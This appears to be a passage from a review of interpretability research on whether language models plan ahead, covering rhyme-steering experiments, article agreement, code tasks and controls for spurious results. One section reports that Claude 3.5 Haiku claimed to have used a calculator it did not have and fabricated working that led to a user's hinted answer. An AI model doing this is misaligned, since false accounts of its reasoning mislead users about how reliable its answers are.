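The only documented test on open models is in an appendix by Maar and colleagues. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 20 couplets ending in "night" and 20 ending in "light", with first lines that strongly suggested the final word. They sampled 500 second lines for each first line and kept only the first lines that led to the intended word at least 80% of the time, which left a handful for each word. They built a vector from these at the newline and used it to steer Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B after the line "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight".

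Steering changed the probability of a given word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. Both effects are smaller than those for whole rhyme families, and the researchers conclude that planning for specific words may emerge only in larger models. They had planned to run the same experiments for specific words as for rhyme families, according to the project's Manifund page. The paper describes one such experiment, on a single test line, and says that similar attempts had similar results.

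The result for Gemma3 27B is still notable because "night" and "light" rhyme, so remembering the sound can't explain why the model favours one over the other, though remembering the topic could. First lines written to suggest "night" probably mention stars or sleep, while those written to suggest "light" may mention lamps or the sun, so a vector built from them could carry the subject as well as the word. If the vector made the whole second line darker in mood, "night" would become the more natural ending without the model having chosen it at the newline.

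A better test would hold the topic constant too. The experimenter could collect first lines about the same scene that all end in "tight", then sort them by whether the model usually finishes the couplet with "night" or "light". Copying the newline state from a "night" line into a "light" line would then change neither the rhyme sound nor the subject. Copying it between two "light" lines would show how often the procedure alone changes the ending. If copying from a "night" line still made the model end with "night", the model would have to be storing something more specific than a rhyme at the newline.

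If the final word didn't match the inserted concept, the model might still be planning in a looser sense. A poet can decide to end a line on an "-ight" sound and choose words that leave room for one, without knowing whether the line will end with "night" or "light". A model that did this would represent only a sound at the newline, but would use it to shape the line from the beginning.

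## Does the model write towards the word it has been given?

A poet who wants to end a line on "green" can prepare for the word, perhaps by setting the line in a meadow, or write whatever comes to mind and add "and green" at the end. Both lines end in the chosen word, so checking only the last word doesn't show which method the poet used. To test for backward planning, in which the ending shapes the words before it, researchers have to look at the rest of the line.

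### Rebuilt lines and stock endings

The eight lines that Lindsey and colleagues published from their injections into Claude 3.5 Haiku include some that lead up to the injected word and some that only end with it. After "Boxes of books, a reader's delight", the model originally described books "Stacked to the ceiling". With "rabbit" injected, it wrote "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit". The verbs suit a rabbit better than pages and come several words before "rabbit", so the injection changed more than the ending. In the line about the chatbot that "loved to chat like a rabbit", nothing before the last word relates to rabbits.

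Most of the lines use stock patterns to reach their endings. Three of the four "rabbit" lines use a comparison with "like a", and three of the four "green" lines put "green" second in a pair of adjectives. But the original versions of these six lines contain neither pattern, so the model seems to have prepared for at least the kind of word it was given.

To test whether the preparation is more specific, an experimenter could inject several nouns into the same poem, delete the last word of each new line, and ask readers to match the lines to the nouns. Readers could probably match "hop and bounce like a" to "rabbit", but would have to guess the noun for "loved to chat like a".

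"Soft and slow like a timid hare" is harder to interpret. The feature may be broader than the word "rabbit", or the injection may have led the model to write "timid", which then made "hare" more likely than "rabbit". In the second case, the model fitted the last word to the line, which is the reverse of backward planning. Backward planning would also produce an ending that suits the line, so a good fit doesn't show which process took place.

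Maar and colleagues print several lines that Gemma2 9B wrote with and without an intervention. After "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", the unmodified model once wrote "And stood for years, a testament to stick". When the researchers steered it at the newline towards words like "core", it wrote "And stood for years, a testament to yore". The two lines differ only in the last word. "Stick" makes no sense there except as a rhyme for "brick", so the model had apparently reached the end of the line without preparing for a rhyme. The other three unsteered lines, including one that describes the house as "a steadfast trick", end in "trick", which fits little better.

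Another set of steered lines from the same model is more mixed. After a first line ending in "weep", steering towards "-ight" produced "the lonely, darkest night", in which both adjectives lead up to the noun. It also produced the stock phrases "day and night" and "with all their might".

### Does the new line suit the new rhyme?

Hanna and Ameisen tested adaptation on a larger scale in five Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They had Qwen-3 32B write couplets on 43 topics and kept 985 first lines. Using newly generated lines reduces the risk that a model is recalling a published couplet. When the researchers steered the rhyme sounds, up to 40% of the new lines ended with the new rhyme, or 60% if a matching vowel counted as a rhyme.

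The researchers first checked whether steering changed the words in between, by counting how many tokens the steered and unsteered lines shared before they diverged. Lines also diverge when a model samples its words at random instead of always taking the most likely one, so they used sampling as a baseline. Steering changed the lines no more than sampling did in the two smallest models, but it made them diverge sooner in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

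But a line can change without the model writing towards the word it was given. In small open models, Jacopin found that an injection at the newline could change the next token and then fade without changing the rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen therefore ran a second test. They took the original line and the steered line, deleted the last word of each, and had the model finish both while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the model had written the steered line to lead up to the new rhyme, it should have finished that line with the new rhyme more often than the original line. But it produced the new rhyme about equally often from either line.

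The researchers also had the model finish the steered lines without steering, and it returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases, about as often as Qwen-3 14B rhymes normally. If the lines had been built for a different ending, the original rhyme should have been hard to reach.

When the model finished its original lines, it produced the original rhyme almost every time. Hanna and Ameisen point out that this figure is inflated because they used only couplets that rhymed. A model that always picks the most likely word will also tend to repeat its own ending when given its own line. The figure therefore may not show that those lines suited the original rhyme better.

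The researchers conclude that the models don't show strong backward planning in couplets, although the results for the larger models lean slightly towards it. The test may have missed weaker effects. The first line stayed in the prompt, so the model could look up the rhyme even if the second line prepared for it poorly. Steering also failed to produce the new rhyme in most cases, so many of the steered lines were probably not written towards it. If the researchers included those lines, any adaptation in the rest would have been harder to detect.

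Another of their experiments shows how a model can produce a rhyme without preparing for it. Hanna and Ameisen took features that become active two to four tokens before a line of verse ends, and strengthened them from near the start of the second line. In all but the smallest model, the rhyming word came more than two tokens early. Sometimes the model then went on rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". A signal that the line was about to end was enough to make the model rhyme, whether or not the rhyme fit the sentence.

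### Steering towards one word in a story

Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the few features that promote a single rhyme word could make a model prepare for that word in prose. They used fragments of 5 to 15 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, because a model is unlikely to be planning much there already. For each model, they chose the ten words with the most such features and set those features to three, five or seven times their original strength.

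Given one fragment, the unsteered model wrote "She saw a cat and started to follow it". With the "night" feature strengthened, it wrote "She saw a cat in the night". The words "in the" lead to "night", unlike "and started to". Steering towards "dream" often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream".

The researchers scored each result on three questions:

- Does the text contain the chosen word?
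- Is the text coherent up to that word?
- Did the model change the earlier words to suit it?

A program could answer the first question. For the second, they used a Claude model, which agreed with their own ratings on 80 of 100 examples and made most of its mistakes by accepting incoherent text. Claude's answers to the third question were unreliable, so they answered it themselves. For each model, they rated 100 texts that had passed the first two checks and differed from the unsteered version before the chosen word appeared.

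Among these texts, the larger models adapted more often. But even in Qwen-3 14B, at most 10% of all steered texts met all three conditions. When the steering was too strong, the model forced the word into sentences where it didn't belong, or wrote little besides that word.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that these features may work by promoting common phrases that end in the chosen word. To write "in the night", a model only needs to have learned that "in the" often comes before "night". This still meets their definition of backward planning, but it is much simpler than building a whole sentence that leads to "night". It would also explain why the effect covers only a few words.

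Comparing the steered stories with unsteered ones in which "night" appears naturally would make the ratings easier to interpret. In coherent English, the words before "night" nearly always fit it, whether or not the writer had "night" in mind when choosing them. Raters might therefore find adaptation in many of the unsteered stories too. If they found it just as often, the ratings of the steered stories would provide little evidence of planning.

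### Finishing the line without the first one

Maar and colleagues looked for adaptation in two ways. First, they compared the model's predictions along the second line with and without steering, counting the positions where the most likely next token changed and those where the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, was above 1. In one couplet, they steered Gemma3 27B from an "-ee" rhyme to an "-ight" rhyme. After the second line's first word, "Now", the most likely next word changed from "it" to "all".

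These measures show where steering changes a line, but not whether the change helps the line reach the rhyme. When the researchers looked only at couplets that rhymed reliably, lines that changed earlier didn't necessarily rhyme better. In some lines, the model produced a suitable rhyming word before the line would naturally have ended.

Their second measure is re-completion, in which the model sees its own second line without the last word or the first line, and finishes it again. For example, after the line about the brick house, Gemma2 9B wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". If it was preparing for the rhyme, it should finish "And stood for years, enduring every" with an "-ick" word more often than it does other lines.

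Maar and colleagues counted how many re-completed lines ended in the right rhyme family. They estimated how often this would happen by chance from how often the lines ended in one of the other families. Every family serves both as the target and as part of the baseline, so differences in how common the sounds are largely cancel out in the average. All 23 models scored above chance.

The researchers repeated the test on steered lines, this time counting endings in the new family. The rates were close to those for unsteered lines, and in Gemma3 27B they were also close when compared family by family.

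The steered lines are better evidence than the unsteered ones. A first line about the moon may lead to a second line about the night sky, which could end in "night" simply because of its subject. With steering, the first line belongs to a different rhyme family, so its subject shouldn't favour the new rhyme.

The steering vector could still carry a topic of its own. Maar and colleagues reduced this risk by balancing the lines from which they estimated the vectors, using five lines for each of 17 words in some families. Balancing helps less with a family such as "-ight", because "night", "light" and "bright" often appear in poems on the same topic.

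Re-completion and Hanna and Ameisen's test measure different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict even though both studies include Qwen-3 14B. Re-completion measures whether the line hints at the rhyme when the model has no other source for it, while Hanna and Ameisen measured whether the line helps a model that already has the rhyme. A weak hint could noticeably raise a low rate in the first test and make almost no difference in the second. The steering in the study of 23 models was also more effective, so more of its steered lines may have been aimed at the new rhyme.

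### Fitting the last word to the line

One objection to re-completion is that a model that improvises also chooses endings that suit its lines. Suppose a model writes "enduring every" without preparing for any rhyme, and then needs a word that rhymes with "brick". It is more likely to choose "trick" than "chick", because "trick" fits the line better. If an experimenter then hides the first line and has the model finish the second again, the model will produce "trick" more often than a word picked at random from the "-ick" family, even though it didn't write the line with "trick" in mind.

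How serious this is depends on which lines the experimenter counts. Suppose that, without a first line, half of a model's unfinished lines would end in an "-ight" word 20% of the time, and the other half 2% of the time. If the model ignores the rhyme until the last word, it writes the same mixture of unfinished lines whatever the rhyme. Without a first line, an average of 11% would then end in an "-ight" word, whether they were written after an "-ight" rhyme or any other.

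Now suppose the experimenter keeps only the lines that originally ended in "-ight" as required, and that these were 90% of the easy lines but only 30% of the hard ones. Three quarters of the remaining lines are then easy, and the average rises to 15.5%. The score is above chance even though the model hasn't planned anything, because the experimenter has thrown out many of the lines that were hard to rhyme.

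Maar and colleagues avoid this version of the problem because they keep every line, including those that failed to rhyme, and count rhyme families instead of exact words. An experimenter who adapted their measure to exact words, or applied it only to successful rhymes, would have this problem.

They don't avoid another kind of selection, which arises because the model's output determines where each line ends. An improvising model could keep adding words until a rhyming word happened to fit, and then stop. The experimenter would cut the line just before that word, at a point where the rhyme was unusually likely. This could produce a score above chance even if none of the earlier words depended on the rhyme. The rhyming words that came too soon show that models don't always reach the natural end of a line before using one. Metre limits the effect, since the second line of a couplet should be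 about as long as the first, but it usually leaves a few places where the line could end.

### A comparison with lines known to be improvised

A better baseline would use lines that the experimenter knows are improvised. The experimenter could make them by running two copies of the same model side by side, with first lines that differ only in their last word. *Where's the Plan?* has suitable pairs, such as two lines about children that end in "laughed in bliss" and "laughed in joy".

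The copy that reads "joy" would write the second line. After each word, the experimenter would check whether the copy that reads "bliss" would add a rhyme for "bliss" next and end the line. If so, that copy would supply the last word. The model would then have chosen the last word and the stopping point to suit "bliss", but it would have written the rest of the line without access to "bliss".

The experimenter would then generate ordinary lines from the "bliss" prompt, delete the last word from both sets, and have the model finish every line with no first line in the prompt. If the ordinary lines led to an "-iss" ending more often, the model must have used the rhyme while writing the earlier words. If both sets led to "-iss" endings equally often, a model that chose the ending late would be enough to explain the original result. The experimenter would need many pairs, because even near-synonyms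 suggest slightly different words.

In the closest existing experiment, Maar and colleagues blocked attention in Gemma3 27B. The model could still rhyme with access to only the last word or only the newline, but it reached its highest re-completion scores only with both. This suggests that access to the rhyme affects how well the rest of the line leads up to it, not just whether the model finds a rhyming word. But blocking attention could also make the line worse in other ways, and Maar and colleagues ran this test on only one model.

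The couplet test by Hanna and Ameisen also avoids much of the objection, because it compares two lines while the model is aiming for the same rhyme. Its mostly negative result should therefore count for more than the above-chance scores, at least for Qwen-3. For the other open models, re-completion is good evidence that lines suit their rhymes, but weaker evidence that the models wrote them to do so.

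### Working backwards from a hinted answer

An arithmetic problem can rule out stock phrases, because the experimenter can calculate which earlier step a given answer requires. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5. The model can't calculate this cosine directly. In one version, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the attribution graph contained no sign of a real calculation. In another version, the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model then gave the cosine as 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

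The attribution graph for this second version shows the model working backwards from the hint. Features for the user's "4" and for the coming multiplication by 5 together activate features for dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model's response away from 0.8.

The value 0.8 is weak evidence by itself, because if the angle is in radians, the true cosine is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8. Changing the hint gave better evidence, since the model produced working that arrived at whatever answer the user suggested. Lindsey and colleagues ran the same test on a problem involving the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate. It always found that the square root of 64 is 8 and reached the correct answer, although it sometimes second-guessed itself.

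The "green" injections don't provide this kind of evidence. A standing bias towards "4" would make the model write "4" more often, but not "0.8". To get from "4" to "0.8", the model has to take into account a step it hasn't written yet. It may simply remember that 4 divided by 5 is 0.8, but it still has to apply that fact in the right direction.

A commenter on Anthropic's post about the research called this faked working a special case of planning ahead, with the hinted number playing the part of the rhyme word. The comparison holds for backward planning, but Claude 3.5 Haiku had to come up with "rabbit" itself and keep it in its activations until the end of the line. The user supplied the "4", which stayed in the prompt, where the model could attend to it at every step. The arithmetic case therefore doesn't test whether a model can set its own goal. Lindsey and colleagues also had a clear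 guess beforehand about what they would find, and their graph doesn't show why the model used the hint at all.

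## Do grammar, question answering and code give clearer evidence?

A language model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun that determines which is correct. "An" is correct before "accountant" and wrong before "bookkeeper", so an experimenter can measure preparation by checking a single word. Couplets have no such rule, and readers can argue about whether "like a starving" prepares for "rabbit".

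The model may not have selected a specific noun, though. "Someone who handles financial records is" could also continue with "an auditor", so to choose "an", the model only has to predict that the next noun will probably start with a vowel sound. Researchers have to examine the model's internal computations to find out whether it was using a specific noun.

Psychologists have used the same rule to test whether people predict words as they read. After "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly", most readers expect "a kite", so "an" should surprise them. In 2005, DeLong, Urbach and Kutas reported that brain responses to the article depended on how predictable it was. *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension* repeated the experiment with 334 people in nine laboratories and found the effect for nouns but not for articles. According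 to *Evaluating the compatibility of predictive coding as a model of linguistic predictability*, the dispute continues, partly because the studies used different methods. Researchers who study a language model have an advantage because they can change its representation of the noun and see whether the article changes.

### Three agreement tasks

Hanna and Ameisen tested the Qwen-3 models on three tasks in which a short word must agree with a later one. The first has 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which require "an". The second has 360 small subtraction problems, and the third has 411 Spanish descriptions of nouns that take either "el" or "la". The table shows how often the models chose the less common form when it was correct, and what happened when the researchers changed the features for the later word.

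| Task | Example | Less common form | Success on that form | Effect of changing the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | Someone who handles financial records is *an accountant* | an | Above 80% only at 14 billion parameters | Large |
| is/are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there *is 1* | is | Perfect from 8 billion parameters | Large |
| el/la | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es *el pulpo* (the octopus) | la | Rises with size but never above 60% | Small |

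A model that ignores the noun can still do well on the more common form, so only the less common form shows whether a model is looking ahead. The two smallest models, for example, always wrote "a", which was right for more than three quarters of the descriptions.

The small models could do the arithmetic, but they didn't use the answer in time to choose the correct verb. When the researchers supplied the correct verb, every model gave the correct number. The small models gave the correct number even after the wrong verb, producing phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

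### From "accountant" to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen found features for "accountant" at the word "is", just before the article. In Qwen-3 14B, these activate other features that promote "an". To test this effect, they set the noun features to zero on examples the model had answered correctly, and raised them to five times their normal strength on examples it had answered wrongly. Zeroing the features made the correct "an" less likely, and boosting them made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect on examples that called for "a", probably because the models write "a" by default and need the noun features only to write "an" instead.

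This design needs a control because a model can only get worse on examples it has answered correctly and better on those it has answered wrongly, so random disturbance might produce the same pattern. Hanna and Ameisen repeated both interventions on the same number of randomly chosen features active at the same position. Setting these features to zero occasionally hurt performance somewhat, but boosting them didn't improve it.

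Boosting also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often fail to write "an" without help. These models had far fewer active noun features when they failed than when they succeeded. They seem to have the connection from noun to article, but don't always activate the noun strongly enough to use that connection.

These effects have a simpler explanation. The direction that a feature for "accountant" adds to the model's state might happen to resemble the direction that makes "an" more likely. Multiplying the feature by five would then promote "an" directly, whether or not the model was preparing for a noun. This boost and a general mechanism that promotes both articles would together be enough to produce the right one.

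Hanna and Ameisen's test with all the other features frozen addresses this possibility. In that test, ablation did less harm, and boosting lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. The direct link therefore can't explain why boosting worked when the other features were free to change.

The researchers also strengthened the noun features while the models continued children's stories. The models often wrote the noun but rarely put "a" or "an" before it. This is further evidence against a direct link, although a noun in a story can also follow "the" or "her".

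The results in other languages are weaker. In the Spanish task, the researchers found few features for the coming noun, so they had little to change. The features they did find were often active on the English word, which has no grammatical gender. The researchers suggest that Qwen-3 isn't good enough at Spanish.

In Chinese, a number must be followed by a measure word that suits the noun, much as English speakers say "a loaf of bread". Hanna and Ameisen took ten sentences that call for different measure words and replaced the noun features in one sentence with those from another. The measure word changed as expected in 20% to 52% of cases, and the rate was generally higher in larger models. When they froze the other features, the effect was about half as large. A direct link from the noun features to the measure word may therefore explain much of the result, perhaps because some measure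 words are close in meaning to their nouns.

Another experiment helps answer the objection that a model may store "an accountant" as a single unit. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong article, the best models still wrote the intended noun in 30% to 40% of cases. A model is unlikely to have stored "a accountant" as a phrase, so these models must be able to represent the noun separately from its article. Hanna and Ameisen base their own reply to the objection on the verb task, where the evidence is less clear. When wrongly given "is", the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters tended to write "1" even when the correct answer was another number. They may only have been keeping the sentence grammatical, but storing "is 1" as a single unit would have the same effect.

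### Changing the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues used the same rule to test question answering in their 23 models. They chose pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart", and wrote questions that suggest one or the other. Each prompt started with two solved examples, with the answers "a bicycle" and "an airplane", which encouraged the models to answer with an article. They built steering vectors as in the rhyme experiments and added them at one token near the end of a new question.

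In every model, steering towards a noun that starts with a consonant made "a" more common and "an" less common, and steering towards one that starts with a vowel did the reverse. The nouns were harder to change. When a question strongly suggested one noun, steering produced the other noun much less often than questions that suggested that other noun did. Steering worked better on neutral questions such as "What large mammal is endangered?", where both "an elephant" and "a whale" are good answers.

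Maar and colleagues conclude that the models plan backward from the answer. But when a model writes "an eye" without steering, it already chooses the article to suit a noun it hasn't written yet. Steering could add to this by showing that the article depends on a representation of the noun, but the evidence for that is incomplete. Both the noun and the article differ in every pair, so the steering vector could carry separate information about each. The researchers also counted nouns and articles separately, so their totals don't show whether both changed in the same answers. Steering between "eye" and "ear" would be a useful control, because it should change the noun without changing "an".

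A smaller test on verbs in Gemma3 27B used questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" Steering was applied at the question mark, between questions with the answer 1 and questions with the answer 3. When the correct answer was 1, steering towards 3 made the model write "are" in 52.8% of cases, but it never wrote "3", the number that was supposed to explain the plural verb. The vector may have carried only the idea of a plural.

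Steering from 3 towards 1 gave better evidence, but only rarely. On average, the model wrote "is" in 9.4% of cases and "1" in 9.0%, compared with 93% and 58% for the question about the keys. If that question was one of the ten test questions with the answer 3, it accounts for almost all of the 9.4% average for "is".

As a control, the researchers typed "is" into the prompt without steering. The model never followed it with "1", so the steered "1" was not just a consequence of the verb. This control would be much less informative in Qwen-3 14B, which tends to write "1" after a supplied "is".

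### Searching for plans in code

Nainani and colleagues looked for planning in computer programs, where later lines often depend on earlier choices. They studied Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers with about 16,000 sparse autoencoder features each. Testing every feature at every position of a 100-token prompt would take more than 40 million experiments (the paper's figure of 4.2 million is ten times too low). Their pipeline narrows the search in five steps:

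1. Choose a token that the model is about to write, and find a small set of features that accounts for at least 60% of that prediction. Counting each position separately, this leaves 20,000 to 30,000 features.
2. Keep the features that also promote a token the model will write later. Group those that promote the same token from the same layer and position, which gives about 50 features per group.
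3. Subtract each group from the model's state at several strengths. Keep the group as a candidate for planning if it meets their definition of precursor influence on the later token and the text still makes sense.
4. Work backwards through the text to find the earliest position where the intervention succeeds.
5. Test the remaining features just before the later token. If they matter only there, label them as improvisation.

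The researchers applied this to a public set of short Python exercises. They took the first 60 that the instruction-trained model solved and could label 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. Planning makes up just over half of the labelled tasks but only 22% of all 60. They don't say how many of the other 36 were unclear and how many showed neither pattern.

The "can't say" cases show why labelling is difficult. In one task, suppressing features for "for" broke a line of code, but "for" already appeared in the prompt. In another, suppressing features for a minus sign made the model write line after line of quotation marks. In a third, suppressing features for an opening bracket made the model repeat "the" endlessly.

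The researchers also ran the pipeline on the carrot couplet, which Gemma-2-2B completed with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature passed both tests for the predictions leading up to the last word. Examining the features behind "habit" by hand, they found one group for sounds such as "et" and another for compulsion, active on phrases such as "had to grab". Features that promote "habit" mattered only at the last token. This fits improvisation, in which the model combines a retained sound with the theme of the first line. But the search covered only features from MLP outputs, so it could have missed a plan stored in another form.

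### Does deleting a "2" show a plan?

One of the tasks that Nainani and colleagues labelled as planning asks for a function that computes tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. After the word "return", Gemma-2-2B normally writes the correct formula:

(n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)) // 6

According to the researchers, the model is already planning for the "2" when it writes the first bracket. When they suppressed features for "2", it wrote "tetrahedral_number(n-1) + 1" instead. This adds 1 to the previous tetrahedral number, which gives the wrong answer. The next token and the ones after it changed, and the "2" disappeared, so the features passed the test.

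But the earliest of these features is at the word "find", in the instruction "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number". The model processes text from left to right, so its state at "find" would be the same if the instruction ended with "the largest number in a list" instead. The feature at that word therefore can't represent a plan for this formula. Features at later positions might reflect a plan, but the published example doesn't isolate them.

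It's unclear which features the researchers suppressed, because the main text gives the token as "2" and the appendix gives it as "1". If the appendix is right, the pipeline's rule should have classified this case as "can't say", because "1" already appears in the prompt.

Even if the features did stand for "2", deleting the digit wouldn't show that the model had planned it. Gemma-2-2B may have been choosing between a familiar formula and a function that calls itself, and written "2" only because the formula contains it. A strong enough intervention could also switch the model from one method to the other. Nainani and colleagues used a strength of −80 here, the same strength that produced the lines of quotation marks in another task. Unlike Hanna and Ameisen, they don't report suppressing random features, so we can't tell how often an arbitrary intervention would pass their test.

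Their sorting example is more convincing. The task is to sort pairs by their second element, and the model writes "sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])". Python counts from zero, so the "1" selects the second element. When the researchers suppressed features for "1" at "sorted", the model closed the bracket after "marks" and left out the sorting rule. The model had already read the task when it reached "sorted". Much like "an", the comma after "marks" has a clear purpose, which is to make room for the rule.

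But sorting by the third element would also require the comma. If the features specify the index, replacing "1" with "2" should leave the comma in place and change only the number in the square brackets. If the comma disappears again, the intervention has probably disrupted the whole sorting rule.

Nainani and colleagues also compared the instruction-trained model with its base version. The base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but 7 of the 13 planning tasks. If the labels were unrelated to difficulty, all six failures would be planning tasks only about once in 80 times. They conclude that instruction training refines planning but doesn't create it. In the tetrahedral task, for instance, the base model had features for both the correct "2" and an incorrect minus sign, and it produced the correct formula when the minus-sign features were suppressed.

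The comparison is suggestive, but the planning tasks may have been harder. Instruction training also doesn't always help. Hanna and Ameisen found that it made Qwen-3 models much better at choosing "is" but slightly worse at choosing "an".

### From one word to a whole line

The a/an experiments are the clearest evidence so far that a word the model hasn't written yet can influence the word before it. But they don't test whether a model can maintain a plan. After writing "an", the model can work out "accountant" again from the description, without retaining its earlier choice. Hanna and Ameisen's main measure, the probability of the correct article, can't show whether it retained that choice.

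The task also leaves the model little to compose. The description supplies the noun, and there are just two articles to choose from, so the model would only need to learn which article goes with each noun. It couldn't get from "rabbit" to "His hunger was like a starving" through such a simple association, because those words have to make sense after the line about the carrot, fit the metre and lead to "rabbit".

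Success with articles doesn't seem to extend to verse. Qwen-3 14B usually writes "an" when it should, but it showed little backward planning in couplets. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan one task at a time, starting with the tasks where planning most reduces their training errors. This could explain the difference, since articles are far more common than couplets in English text. Maar and colleagues similarly found that the attention heads that carry rhyme information contribute little to question answering.

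Researchers could narrow the gap between the two kinds of test by moving the noun further from the article. In German, the article must match the noun's gender even when adjectives separate them, as in "die kleine graue Maus" (the little grey mouse) and "der kleine graue Hund" (the little grey dog). The adjectives are the same in both phrases, so only the article depends on which noun follows. An experimenter could add adjectives one at a time and measure how far ahead the features for "Maus" still affect the choice of "die".

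## Could the intervention itself produce the result?

An injected concept can change a model's output in the way that a planning account predicts, even if the model doesn't plan. In September 2026, Jacopin showed how this can happen by applying the intervention used on Claude 3.5 Haiku to four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. As in Haiku, the intervention worked at only one position, but that position was next to the word the model was about to write, several words after the newline. Injecting the concept at the newline changed how the line began but not its rhyme.

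### Three claims in one graph

Lindsey and colleagues injected "green" at one token after another and found an effect only at the newline. Jacopin divides that result into three claims:

- **One effective position.** The intervention works at a single token and does nothing elsewhere.
- **The newline.** That token is the line break before the line, well ahead of the rhyme.
- **A plan.** Features for the planned word are active there before the model begins the line.

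The first claim is compatible with improvisation. If the injection works at the last token before the rhyme, it may only be directly affecting the choice of the next word. Showing that the model plans requires the other two claims.

Jacopin tested Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and two Qwen3 models, using six public cross-layer transcoders and one consumer graphics card. No available tool could draw attribution graphs for these transcoders on that hardware, so Jacopin couldn't find planned-word features by tracing back from a finished line. Jacopin instead started from the features, comparing the vector each one contributes with the vector for every token in the vocabulary. Jacopin kept the features that best matched an English word and used a pronouncing dictionary to sort them by rhyme. This produced 287 features for one Gemma transcoder.

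This search finds features that push the model to write a word. In the Haiku graph, these features would correspond to the group active at "starving" that promotes "rabbit" as the next word, not to the "rabbit" feature at the newline. The search would miss a feature that represents a planned word without directly promoting it.

The models also needed help to rhyme. Gemma 2 2B never rhymed when given a single line, but did so 78% of the time after an opening couplet with a different rhyme. The prompts were therefore four-line poems without their last word, such as one that ends "She wandered in the dark about, / And found a hidden passage". For this poem, Jacopin suppressed the features for "-out" words, injected the feature for "around", and measured the probability of "around" as the next word. Jacopin repeated this at every token of the prompt, using eight strengths.

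### The effect sits next to the missing word

In the "passage" poem, injecting "around" at the last token of the prompt raised its probability to 0.46. The same injection at any of the three line breaks left the probability at about one in 20 million, the same as with no intervention.

Jacopin ran the full test on seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. The effect peaked at the last token in six of them and one token earlier in the seventh. A reanalysis covered 444 older sweeps, each pairing a prompt with a different injected word. In 247 of them, the highest point was more than ten times the typical level, and all 247 peaked at the last token.

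The table shows the strongest effect in each of the seven combinations.

| Model | Transcoder | Rhyme pushed down | Best strength | Increase over baseline | Probability of the injected word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | mntss, 426,000 features | -out | 25 | 9,974,880× | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | mntss, 524,000 features | -ee | 25 | 806,260× | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | BlueLightAI, 16,000 per layer | -ation | 25 | 33,860× | 0.009 |
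| Qwen3 0.6B | BlueLightAI, 20,000 per layer | -teen | 1 | 157× | 0.0000045 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | BlueLightAI, 20,000 per layer | -teen | 5 | 16.4× | 0.0000018 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | BlueLightAI, 20,000 per layer | -ation | 10 | 5.4× | 0.0000015 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | BlueLightAI, 20,000 per layer | -ation | 2.5 | 3.8× | 0.0000008 |

Only the first two would noticeably change what the model writes. An increase of 33,860 times still leaves the word with a probability below 1%, so Jacopin recommends reporting the probability itself and the baseline alongside any ratio.

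In these models, injection therefore works at only one position, as claimed, but that position is not the newline. The newline injections had plenty of opportunity to take effect, since 6 to 25 tokens followed them.

### Random features peak in the same place

A reviewer of an earlier version objected that an injection at the last token has the most direct route to the next word. An injection at an earlier token can affect that word only if attention carries it forward. Any feature might therefore have its largest effect at the last token, whether or not it is related to rhyme.

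To test this, Jacopin took the three combinations with the largest effects and replaced the injected feature with ten random features from the same layer, then with ten random directions of the same length. For each random feature, Jacopin also measured the probability of the word that the feature promotes most. This probability peaked at the last token for all ten random features in Gemma, nine of ten in Llama and six of ten in Qwen3. The remaining features had no peak anywhere.

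So the location of the peak isn't evidence about rhyme, but its height is more informative. No random feature raised the probability of its own word above 0.003, while the chosen features reached 0.48 in Gemma and 0.85 in Llama. In Qwen3, the chosen feature beat the best random one by only a factor of four, so Jacopin doesn't count that result as specific to the feature.

This control also bears on Claude 3.5 Haiku. If an arbitrary intervention has the most effect at the last token, a position's sensitivity alone can't explain why inserting "green" worked at the newline and failed nearer the end of the line. The results probably differ because Jacopin selected features that promote a word as output, not ones that stand for a planned word. But nobody has published the same random-feature sweep for Haiku, so the newline could still be a sensitive position there for other reasons.

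### Dead salmon and untrained networks

Jacopin also ran the whole procedure on versions of Gemma with either random, untrained weights or shuffled trained weights. Shuffling the weights within each part of the network keeps their overall statistics but destroys what they encode. With the same features and prompts, the largest increase was 3.5 times with random weights and 99 times with shuffled weights, compared with almost ten million times in the trained model.

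Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, make the general case for such controls. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found areas of the fish's brain whose signal seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance matches.

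Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has its own version of the dead salmon problem. Researchers have used probes, sparse autoencoders and several causal methods to obtain plausible explanations from untrained networks. In one demonstration, Méloux and colleagues ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of BERT, an older language model, with random weights. A simple probe could still partly tell positive reviews from negative ones, because random weights scramble the words of a review without erasing the differences between them.

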